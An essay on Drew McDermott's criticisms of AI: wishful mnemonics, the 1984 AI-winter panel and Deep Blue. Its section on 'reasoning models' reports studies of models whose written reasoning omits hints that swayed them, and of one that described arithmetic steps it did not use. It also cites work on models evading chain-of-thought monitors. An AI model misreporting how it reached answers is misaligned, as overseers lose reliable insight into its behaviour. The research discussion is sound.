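# Drew McDermott's criticism of artificial intelligence, 1976 to 2012, and how it has held up

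## The 1976 essay on naming programs after what one hopes they do

Drew McDermott (1949–2022) was an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) and became one of the field's harshest critics. He earned his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined the Yale faculty in 1976 and retired in 2018, according to Beecher & Bennett's obituary, *Drew V. McDermott*. He worked mainly on planning, which involves designing programs that find a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In *Mind and Mechanism* (2001) he argued that people are themselves machines, so he accepted the goal of building a machine that thinks. He objected to his colleagues' methods and to what they let themselves believe about their results.

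In 1976 most AI was symbolic, meaning that programs manipulated explicit symbols using hand-written rules. The field was facing criticism. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked its premises, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill had told the British government that AI's prospects were poor. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) links Lighthill's verdict and a similar American one to sharp cuts in funding.

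In his 1987 paper "A Critique of Pure Reason", McDermott criticised logicism, the programme of building AI on logical deduction, just as severely. Reichgelt (1987) pointed out that McDermott had once been a logicist himself. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, while Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, teased him as a disillusioned believer, but one too reasonable to have rejected logic altogether.

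### Three bad habits

McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) in the April newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. He placed the field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and was half proud of this because he thought weird ideas were the only route to progress. Jocelyn Paine (2009), in a note of the same title for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, summarised his complaint: the taste for weird ideas had combined with hacker culture and crippled the field's self-discipline. McDermott then ridiculed three habits, which he admitted he had himself.

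He called one of them the wishful mnemonic. In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds the reader what a piece of code does. It is wishful if it instead describes what the author would like the code to do. Paine gives "theorem", "understand" and "is a" as examples. In 1972, McDermott and Gerald Sussman, later his doctoral adviser, had already criticised the programming language PLANNER in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, partly because its basic operations had "powerful names whose power is only superficial".

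Three pages of the 1976 essay concern "is a" alone. AI researchers of the time often stored knowledge in a semantic network, a diagram of labelled points joined by labelled links. A typical entry joined HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND by a link called IS-A. A human reader sees a fact about happiness, but the program has only two tokens and a link, and what it can do with them depends entirely on the code that follows such links. That code usually just copies properties from the more general point to the more specific one, so if the network holds nothing about states of mind, there is nothing to copy. The English phrase also covers more than one relation. In "Fido is a dog" it means that an individual belongs to a class, and in "a dog is a mammal" it means that one class is included in another. Code that ignores the difference will go from "dogs are numerous" to "Fido is numerous".

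McDermott next criticized the hope that programs, or the modules inside one program, would cooperate well if only they could talk to each other in natural language. He replied that the whole problem is "getting the hearer to notice what it has been told", a line that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, quotes in *Truly Part of You* on the site Read the Sequences. If one module sends another an English sentence, the second still has to work out which of its stored beliefs the sentence bears on, what to revise and what to do next. Putting the message in English doesn't reduce this work and in fact adds to it.

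The essay's puzzles about the word "the" show this. Paine lists several, including "the finger of the hand", "the left arm of the chair" and "the barn that burned down and was rebuilt". A data structure with a slot for each part of a hand offers five candidates for "the finger". The barn is harder, because a program that keeps a single record for it must mark it as both destroyed and standing. If the program opens a second record for the new building, neither record fits the whole phrase, since the first describes a barn that was never rebuilt and the second a barn that never burned. People read the phrase without noticing any difficulty, so a programmer can easily forget that somebody has to solve it.

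Teams of language models now routinely give each other tasks in English, as in the picture McDermott mocked. I don't think this weakens his argument much, because he was objecting to the order of events.

In 1976 researchers hoped that conversations between programs would spare them the work of building programs that could make use of an English sentence. But developers did that work first, by training models on enormous quantities of text, and the conversations came afterwards.

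The last of the three habits has its own heading in the essay, "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented". In McDermott's account, a researcher writes version I of a program, finds its shortcomings, and then acts as though finding them were the same as having written version II. Paine, who enjoyed this part most, adds that the researcher thereby inhibits further research. A newcomer earns little credit for building a program already treated in the literature as finished, and cannot learn from version II because there is no program to run. Version II presumably has shortcomings too, which will stay hidden until someone writes it.

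McDermott ended by granting that most AI workers were responsible people and that other fields had faults just as bad. He added that saying anything good about anyone was "beyond the scope of this paper".

### The renaming test

Mitchell quotes the passage for which people remember the essay. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question": he assumes the very thing that he built the program to show. He may mislead many people, and himself above all. McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone, himself included, that G0034 implements some part of understanding. (Lisp, the main AI language of the time, has a function that produces meaningless symbols of this kind, called gensyms.)

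A program might answer questions about short stories set in restaurants. If its author renames the main loop, the program runs exactly as before, because the computer never used the English meaning of the name. Any confidence the author then loses in the program must have come from the name.

The author then has to describe what G0034 does. It might spot the word "restaurant", fetch a stored outline of a typical visit (sit down, order, eat, pay) and use it to fill gaps in the story. Given a story in which Ann goes to a restaurant and orders soup, the program correctly answers that she ate soup. But the outline alone predicts that answer, so the answer is not evidence that the program does anything more.

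Evidence would come from a story for which understanding and outline-filling give different results. Ann orders soup, the kitchen catches fire, and everyone runs into the street. If the program still has Ann eating soup and leaving a tip, the outline explains its whole performance. If it handles the fire, and many other surprises its author did not foresee, the author has begun to justify the name, at least for stories of roughly this sort.

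The test shifts the burden of proof without setting how much proof is enough, and someone who holds that no mechanical process could ever count as thinking will not accept any performance by G0034 as proof. A terrible name also doesn't show that a program is bad. Still, "until proven innocent" allows that a researcher could show a program deserves its name, as one would expect from McDermott, who believed that machines could think.

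Yudkowsky proposed a stricter version of this test. McDermott renamed one item, so that happiness became a kind of G1073, and remarked that the result "looks much more dubious". In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky renames everything, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and observes that nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. His version tests whether the structure alone determines the meaning, which is a slightly different question. Three bare tokens fail. A very large network might pass, because the pattern of connections could narrow down what each symbol stands for. A program with a camera might also pass, if its G1072 became active only when a hamburger was in view. McDermott's milder version is enough to show when a programmer has been misled by his own labels.

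### The General Problem Solver

One famous case available to McDermott was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. Peter Norvig, in the textbook chapter *GPS: The General Problem Solver*, describes the vision as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Simon announced that there were "now in the world machines that think".

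In a 1976 passage that C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* reproduces, McDermott wrote that "GPS" had become a colourless term for "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles". The full name, General Problem Solver, had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He proposed LFGNS instead, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The proposed name is a joke, but it is also a fair description. GPS compares the present state of a puzzle with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If that operation is not yet possible, GPS first works on the smaller goal of making it possible. The "network" is the states and the operations that connect them, and the "local features" are the differences that guide the search.

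A reader can more or less predict from the words "local-feature-guided" where the program will struggle, but would not expect from "General Problem Solver" that three blocks could give it trouble. C2 Wiki mentions one such case that Norvig uses, the Sussman anomaly. Block C is on top of A, with B beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver that begins with "A on B" moves C out of the way and puts A on B, then has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, and must undo that to reach A. The short solution (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B) requires working on both goals at once.

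McDermott's criticism of the name "General Problem Solver" was fairer than his criticism of the program itself. Newell and Simon had made an advance by separating the method of solution from the description of the problem, and the planning research in which McDermott made his career drew a good deal on that work.

### Mitchell's revival of the term

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists "the lure of wishful mnemonics" among four fallacies she blames for overconfident predictions about AI. She applies the term to any word associated with human intelligence that people use to describe how programs behave or are evaluated. Her examples include an IBM executive's statement that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a DeepMind researcher's remark that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end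 of a match.

Mitchell doesn't think it is enough to answer that this is shorthand and the engineers know what they mean. She argues that the shorthand misleads the public and the press, and that it unconsciously shapes how experts think about their own systems. For the effect on experts, which concerned McDermott most, she offers telling quotations but no measurements, and her paper doesn't compare researchers who use the loaded words with researchers who don't.

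Her extension of the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare programs, seems to me the most useful part.

Researchers name these tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as "Reading Comprehension" or "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best programs outscored people on both, and the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a program could often score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. If the test were named G0034, the press would report that a program had beaten crowd workers on G0034, and readers would ask what G0034 measures.

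Another of Mitchell's examples, "machine learning", has dated. She doubted that "learning" was the right word, because what a program learned so often failed to carry over to new situations. A single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems, so the evidence on transfer looks very different. McDermott's test should work this way, since the verdict on a name can change when the evidence does. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) concludes that researchers should turn such words into descriptions precise enough to test. The 1976 essay is still cited, including in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis of AI language and hype.

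### "Reasoning" and "thinking" in language models

Since late 2024, AI companies have sold "reasoning models", language models that write a long passage of text before they answer. Many products label this passage "thinking". No programmer wrote a loop called UNDERSTAND in these systems. Training sets billions of unnamed numbers, so the model's internal parts start out with no more suggestive a name than McDermott's G0034. The people who describe and sell the model add the hopeful words later.

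We can call the passage "the preliminary text" and ask what it does. It is certainly associated with better answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its preliminary texts grew much longer.

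That does not show that the text helps because of its meaning. *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam, Gundawar and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on mazes. Each training example contained the steps of a standard search algorithm followed by the correct path, so the researchers could check mechanically whether a model's steps were valid. Models often reached a correct path after invalid steps. The researchers then trained models on steps that belonged to a different maze, and these models did about as well, in some cases better. Small models trained only on mazes are very different from commercial ones, but the experiment shows that writing out steps and then reaching the right answer is not enough to show that a model used those steps to get it.

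In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether the preliminary text truthfully reports how the model reached its answer. They gave models each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently played a part, so the researchers checked whether the text mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

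In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025) planted no hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. They found this pattern in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its preliminary text switched on. The same Claude model did badly in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment measured how often the model acknowledged a hint that had already swayed it, rather than how often it contradicted itself across ordinary questions.

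The difficulty of the task also matters. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, so the text it does write may play no part in producing the answer. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, made the hints complicated enough that a model had to calculate to use them, and the calculation then tended to appear in the text. So "reasoning" fits the preliminary text best on problems too hard to solve without it.

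The best evidence that a model makes inferences in the ordinary sense comes from the internal activity of one that wrote no preliminary text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, but the researchers found a group of internal features, patterns of activity that respond to a particular subject, which represented Texas and lay between the two. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. An intermediate step is a good candidate for the word "reasoning" if altering it changes the conclusion in the right way, whatever the researchers call it.

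The same study contains one of the clearest cases of misreporting. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes in parallel, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. The researchers warned that their technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer models have since replaced all those in these experiments, so the percentages describe the systems of 2025.

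### Whether a science can do without suggestive names

Scientists often name things before they understand them, and do well out of it. Darwin's "natural selection" borrowed from the work of animal breeders, and critics complained that it implied someone doing the selecting. Darwin kept the phrase, and the comparison with breeding kept suggesting things to look for. On this view a researcher who writes UNDERSTAND above a loop has stated a hypothesis, and one who writes G0034 has thrown it away. (Nobody could maintain a program full of gensyms either.)

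McDermott's own proposals answer part of this. He recommended gensyms "in key places" as a check on the programmer's admiration, and he offered a name for GPS that describes its mechanism. A descriptive name leaves out the claim that the mechanism amounts to intelligence, which he wanted the researcher to argue for openly.

Phil Agre, who came out of AI research himself, thought the problem went deeper than labels. In a 1997 essay that *wishful mnemonics* quotes at length, he described AI's practical aim as building systems whose operation people can narrate in words like "reasoning", "planning" and "learning". Researchers give each word a formal definition and invite anyone who dislikes it to formalise the word differently and build a working system. Agre did not accuse them of conscious deception, but he thought the vagueness of these words made a method look more widely applicable than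 it is and kept its designers from conceiving of alternatives. If he is right, renaming a loop will not help a researcher who still thinks in the old vocabulary. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2023), whom the same post discusses, go further, holding that any system current methods can produce in the short run is a "decoy" for cognition. The Texas experiment is a reason to avoid that claim, which McDermott never made.

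That experiment also shows how a suggestive name can be useful. The researchers could have left the pattern of activity as a number. They called it "Texas", which implied, as a number would not have, that replacing it with California should change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had still answered Austin, they would have had to withdraw the name.

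## The 1984 panel on a possible AI winter

By 1984 AI had become a business. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applies rules programmers collected from a human specialist. For example, a program that checks computer orders might have the rule "if the cabinet holds more than six circuit boards, add a second power supply." The program keeps a list of facts about the order, finds rules whose conditions those facts satisfy, adds their conclusions to the list, and repeats this until the rules produce nothing new.

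MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, helped turn this into something a company could sell. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), its developers kept the medical rules separate from the code that applied them, so a vendor could remove the rules and sell the empty "shell" for buyers to fill with rules about another subject. Filling the shell was the main expense, since writing rules took so much labor. MYCIN's first 475 rules took twenty person-years, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

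Investors kept putting money into AI anyway. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a conference paper comparing the 1980s boom with the present one, gives the usual estimate of about $1 billion invested in 1985 alone. IBM and General Motors built expert systems for their own use. New firms sold expert-system shells, consulting, and "Lisp machines", computers designed to run Lisp programs quickly.

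Governments were spending too. Japan set aside $850 million in 1981 for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build machines that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. (The figure comes from *AI winter*, an online encyclopedia article archived in 2014.) In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The plan called for expert systems with 30,000 rules that could fire 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second.

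### McDermott's worst case

McDermott opened a panel on a possible AI winter at the 1984 conference of AAAI, the American AI association, in Austin, Texas. The transcript appeared in the Fall 1985 issue of *AI Magazine* as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field, who feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster.

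In McDermott's worst case, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses by 1989 because its driverless vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's project also fails, and the Japanese government gives up on computing. Every startup fails. Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the cold and darkness that scientists thought would follow a nuclear war. Someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a loss of funding for nuclear weapons.

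McDermott then said, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen", a sentence that retellings tend to omit. He said the same of a milder version. He wanted researchers to make sure it didn't happen by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public", and he asked the panel how much of the mismatch between expectation and reality was the field's own fault. He could have cited the term "expert system", which was a wishful mnemonic. The National Research Council later counted the term among the technology's biggest problems because it implied a level of ability that the programs often lacked.

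So McDermott neither coined the term "AI winter" nor predicted one, though some writers credit him with the prediction. If his opening speech forecast anything, it was that no winter would come.

The most familiar version of the story, in *AI winter*, has a different mistake. It names Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, as the people who warned the business world at the meeting. Minsky was not on the panel. The transcript mentions him only once, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop says that he and Minsky had just helped at a seminar run by Isaac Asimov in New York state. *AI Magazine* does not include Minsky in the byline of McDermott and colleagues. Some retellings replace Minsky with John McDermott, which is also wrong, because John McDermott argued that the danger was small.

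Nobody on the panel proposed the chain reaction described in the encyclopedia article, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. Schank, the most frightened speaker, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

### Who would stop paying, and why

Schank, who taught at Yale and had started companies of his own, was worried about the AI groups that Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Exxon and other big businesses had set up. Because there were not enough trained people to staff them, many members had learned the subject from a book. He feared that these groups would produce less than their employers hoped, and that the company presidents would then complain about the wasted millions to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the DARPA officials who understood the research.

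Schank also feared a "dark ages" in which nobody did the science, even if there was money for it. A DARPA representative had told him that the agency had more research funds than researchers to spend them on, because the researchers were leaving to build products. Schank admitted that he had helped raise hopes for the field. A decade earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He now conceded, "It's been ten years. I haven't done them."

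John McDermott, whose program R1 configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was the standard success story of the boom, doubted that disappointment leads people to withdraw support. He went through four mistaken beliefs a customer might hold: that AI can already do almost anything, that a one-day course is enough to build a system, that every project succeeds, and that a finished system never errs. He thought that in each case the customer would find out the truth and carry on.

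Some of the audience challenged him on this. When one questioner asked for successful expert systems other than R1, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much money most of them saved. Another told him that the companies with the real money did have high hopes, including those training their staff with a book and a tutorial. His argument also has a gap, because a customer who learns what a technology can really do may sensibly decide to stop paying for it.

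Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI programmes at DARPA, expected many failures and a "shakeout" among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but he thought government funding would hold steady or rise. He drew on about three years at a Navy procurement command, where he had seen practically every computing project run into trouble, yet the Navy had kept buying because enough of them worked. When a questioner reminded him that DARPA had dropped its speech-understanding programme in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

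B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University forecast an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would get smaller and less fragile without bursting. Useful techniques would pass into ordinary software, and researchers would go back to research. He thought people were mistaking weak theories for strong ones and assuming that more of the same would work. He mocked this attitude with the line "Let's run 30,000 rules", using the exact number in DARPA's plan.

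Waldrop, who wrote for *Science*, expected the sensational coverage to fade but made no forecast about money. He advised researchers to pay more attention to the public's fears about surveillance and lost jobs, which he thought were as strong as its hopes.

### How the forecasts turned out

McDermott's five years ended in 1989. The table continues into the 1990s because some of the programmes ended then and the best industry figures, from the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, date from those years.

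| Expectation in 1984 | What happened | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: Strategic Computing collapses | Spending peaked at $132 million in 1988. The programme ended quietly on 30 June 1993, after about $1 billion | Wrong | Roland and Shiman |
| Worst case: autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | The land vehicle averaged 14 km/h in November 1987. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 | It rolled, then lost its funding | Roland and Shiman |
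| Worst case: the Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan leaves computing | The project had not met its 1981 goals by 1991. Japan stayed in computing and led in some areas of AI | Mostly right about the project, wrong about Japan | *AI winter*; *Critical Technology Assessment* |
| Worst case: every startup fails | Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until buyers took them over in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge until at least 2007, IntelliCorp until 2019 | Wrong | Senator |
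| Worst case: large companies lose interest | 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI in the early 1990s | Wrong | *Critical Technology Assessment* |
| Worst case: money dries up | DARPA's AI and robotics budget fell from $47 million (1987) to under $31 million (1989) | Right about one agency only | Roland and Shiman |
| Worst case: researchers rename their work | Proposals avoided "AI" and used terms such as "decision support" | Right | Senator |
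| Schank: company complaints lead to defence cuts | Cuts came, on the judgement of DARPA's own computing chief | Partly right about the cuts, wrong about the cause | Roland and Shiman |
| John McDermott: disappointment does not end funding | AI vendors' revenues more than doubled from 1988 to 1993, though dozens of vendors came and went | Right about customers, wrong about DARPA | *Critical Technology Assessment* |
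| Ohlander: a shake-out, with government money sustained | The Lisp machine market, worth half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987. Federal AI research ran at about $150 million a year from 1989 to 1994 | Right, except about his own agency | *AI winter*; *Critical Technology Assessment* |
| Chandrasekaran: an "AI dusk" | Rule-processing became a feature of ordinary database software | Closest overall | Senator |

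McDermott correctly doubted the worst case, but he also doubted the milder one, which did happen. The shake-out among suppliers and the cut of more than a third in funding from the field's main funder can fairly be called a mild winter.

Disappointment with AI played a smaller part in the collapse of the Lisp machine than the word "winter" implies. Lisp machines sold at high prices as long as ordinary computers ran Lisp badly. Once Sun Microsystems and others sold cheaper general-purpose workstations that ran it well, customers bought those instead and could keep using AI software on them.

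Senator lists problems with expert systems themselves. They gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, and cost a lot to maintain. Many also handled only a small part of a job. A perfect diagnosis program, for example, would save doctors little time, because they spend little of their time on diagnosis. Vendors' revenues were growing, but four publicly traded AI companies examined in the *Critical Technology Assessment* lost $106 million between 1988 and 1993 on sales of $473 million.

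The land vehicle is an odd case because it kept passing its tests. Martin Marietta built it, a huge white box on eight wheels, and ran it on a site near Denver. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road in just under eighteen minutes. It had trouble with shadows, mud on the tarmac, and glare from polished pebbles in low autumn sun. Its programmers needed different road-following methods for flat ground, hills and curves. Even so, in November 1987 it beat its required average speed by 4 km/h and steered around plastic rubbish bins.

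A review panel arrived the next day. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the engineers were looking for existing techniques to get through demonstrations instead of integrating new research. The Army had little interest in the vehicle, and one officer objected that it would be too easy a target. DARPA cancelled the vehicle five months later, then started new programmes for unmanned ground vehicles in the early 1990s.

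Federal funding for AI research seems to have grown rapidly from 1984 to 1988 and then levelled off, though this depends on what one counts. The National Research Council's figures rise from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, but they seem to include most of the Strategic Computing budget, much of which went on chips and parallel computers. Without that budget, funding rose from $57 million to $159 million. The Commerce Department's estimate for the following years, about $150 million, is close to the lower 1988 figure, although the two bodies may have drawn the boundaries of AI differently.

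Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, was largely responsible for the agency's cuts during that plateau. A deficit-reduction law had already tightened the office's budget the year before. According to Roland and Shiman, Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle but that its current methods would not scale up to real problems, and he compared pursuing AI with those methods to rowing to the moon. He preferred to spend the money on parallel computers. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon presented three years of measured progress in speech recognition, navigation and language processing, he told them he "didn't see any new ideas".

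This happened without an angry company president, so Schank was wrong about the mechanism. It also weakens John McDermott's position, because Schwartz stopped paying even though he was about as well informed as a funder can be. However, Schwartz's superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the basic research money for 1991.

The renaming is weaker evidence of a winter than it looks, because it had begun by 1984, when money was plentiful. During the panel's question time, someone from a very large company said that its four-person AI group was replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether, to keep expectations down. This was more or less the self-discipline McDermott had asked for. In his 1988 address as president of AAAI, Raj Reddy disputed that a winter had arrived, calling it "mythical" and saying that he saw flowers blooming.

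### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but this is not a winter in the 1984 sense, in which researchers cannot get money. Nor does a lower share price make any model less capable. The Lisp machine market vanished while sales of other AI products were growing. But research now depends on the market more directly than it did then. In the early 1990s the federal government paid for about three-quarters of American AI research. Senator reports that corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, and that the cost of large models has drawn researchers from universities into companies. A long slump could therefore reduce research funding even if the government did not cut its own. Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways: disillusionment, as the expert-systems boom did; slow deflation, as people learn what the technology is good for; or "explosion",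 in which the technology justifies the excitement and transforms the world. He hopes for slow deflation and thinks it the most likely. But he was writing soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 improve the odds of an explosion. A fall in share prices would not rule that out, since internet shares crashed in 2000 and Senator still uses the internet as his example of a boom that proved justified.

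## The 1997 article on Deep Blue and what counts as intelligence

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* reproduces the moves of the match.

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, and McDermott then told his introductory AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. This forecast proved wrong within fifteen months, and it was doubtful even when he made it, because Deep Blue had won the opening game of the 1996 match. The New York Times' *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, published a week after that match, summed up the general feeling that people were still the smartest things on the planet, "for a little while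 longer anyway".

McDermott admitted the mistake in the first paragraph of *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). The New York Times ran a shorter version on 14 May, three days after the last game. (One bibliography gives 13 May, but McDermott's note on the long version and the newspaper version's catalogue entry both give the 14th.) Commentators were rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. McDermott agreed, but thought their usual reason was bad.

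### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by game-tree search, which examines many possible sequences of moves and replies. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, and each allows about 35 replies, so looking two moves ahead for each side gives about 1.5 million sequences. The program scored the position at the end of each sequence, mostly by counting pieces and judging how well they were placed. It then worked backwards, assuming that each player would pick their best move.

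Suppose move A wins a queen if the opponent blunders but loses a rook against the best reply, while move B wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. The program plays B. If it examined B first, it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that loses the rook, without examining any other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, greatly reduces the search without ever changing the program's choice.

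### Why "blind" search proves so little

The commentators' usual reason was that Deep Blue did not understand chess positions and only searched through them blindly. IBM encouraged this view. On its website, it promised progress on hard problems but said that the progress wouldn't come from "any artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, on the mailing list Humanist).

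McDermott's reply starts from the claim that a theory of intelligence must explain it in terms of parts that have none. If a theory of chess skill includes a component that understands chess, it leaves that understanding unexplained. He expected the same to hold for brains, since he thought people were machines. Each neuron carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, and none of these operations shows intelligence on its own.

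His other premise is that people can't observe how their own minds work. When someone told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences a second, he would ask, "How do you know?" The usual answer was that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of nearly everything that goes on in their heads. McDermott himself doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does. He suggested that much of their skill might come from comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. The right position "just occurs" to the grandmaster, and we call that insight. If a computer did the same thing, we would see it laboriously check all 10,000 and call it blind.

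His other example was speech recognition. Most systems of the time used Hidden Markov Models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker intends. Each state has probabilities of producing various acoustic signals and of leading to other states, and the program looks for the series that best accounts for the signals it receives. McDermott hoped his readers would find it silly for a listener to object that she does nothing of the kind and simply hears the word and finds it familiar, since she has no idea how she recognises it.

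McDermott's argument works against the inference that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent because its mechanism was blind. If every mechanism is blind when seen close up, blindness can't be what separates Deep Blue from Kasparov. But the argument doesn't show that Deep Blue was thinking, because a thermostat has blind parts too.

McDermott also took a more doubtful step. He said that if the grandmaster's unconscious comparison yields intelligent results, then essentially the same results are intelligent when a program gets them by an explicit method. The philosopher Ned Block had published a counterexample in 1981, an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible course of an hour's conversation. It would talk like a person by looking up each answer, and Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

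McDermott answered at length in a 2013 manuscript, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He estimated that the table would need about 10^17,500 entries, whereas the observable universe has room for only about 10^185 of the smallest volumes physicists use. He also argued that such a table might be produced by automatically rewriting, or "optimizing", a program that modelled a human mind. Anyone who grants mental states to the original program should then grant them to the table. This position is more careful than his 1997 one. He claims only that nobody can dismiss the table out of hand, and he assumes that a computational model of the mind may be possible, which some of his opponents deny.

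McDermott's best-known line compares denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The comparison is a good illustration but adds little to the argument. Everyone agrees that an airplane flies if it stays in the air under its own power, but the critics were disputing whether any performance is enough to count as thinking.

### Critics of the time

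In "How Hard Is Chess?", published in *Time*, David Gelernter, another Yale computer scientist, called it absurd to think that Deep Blue had a mind. He argued that it wanted nothing, feared nothing and took no pleasure in winning. McDermott's argument doesn't address this objection, because he was discussing intelligence and had deliberately left questions about awareness for later.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer partly agreed with McDermott. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), he shared McDermott's main premise, pointing out that Kasparov's intuition is neurons firing although it doesn't feel like that. Yet he also made the kind of claim McDermott criticized, that computers do not reason or think but "simply calculate". (He wrote that Deep Blue picked the highest-scoring outcome out of 36 billion, but a program that did this would play terribly because it would be counting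 on its opponent's help.) The second game impressed him. Kasparov had steered for a closed position, in which the pieces were locked in and there was little to calculate, and Deep Blue slowly squeezed him in a style that grandmasters took for human. Krauthammer concluded that the machine had passed a Turing test limited to chess, meaning that observers could not tell its play from a person's.

Krauthammer saw in Deep Blue the first glimpse of machines that would outgrow human control, while McDermott saw a narrow program that had got better through many small improvements. Impressions of humanlike play were weak evidence of intelligence. Kasparov took one puzzling sacrifice for a sign of human intelligence, but Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, revealed long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move and had played one at random, according to the Science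 History Institute's *Thinking Machines*.

Campbell also said that nobody could ever know for sure why Deep Blue had made a particular move, which Krauthammer called the scariest moment of the match. McDermott wrote that chess masters would find a log of its computations "perfectly intelligible", and that this was why IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match. Both claims can be partly right. A master can follow a line of play in the log and see its point, but "perfectly" was too strong, because nobody can review billions of lines to find out why the program chose one move over another.

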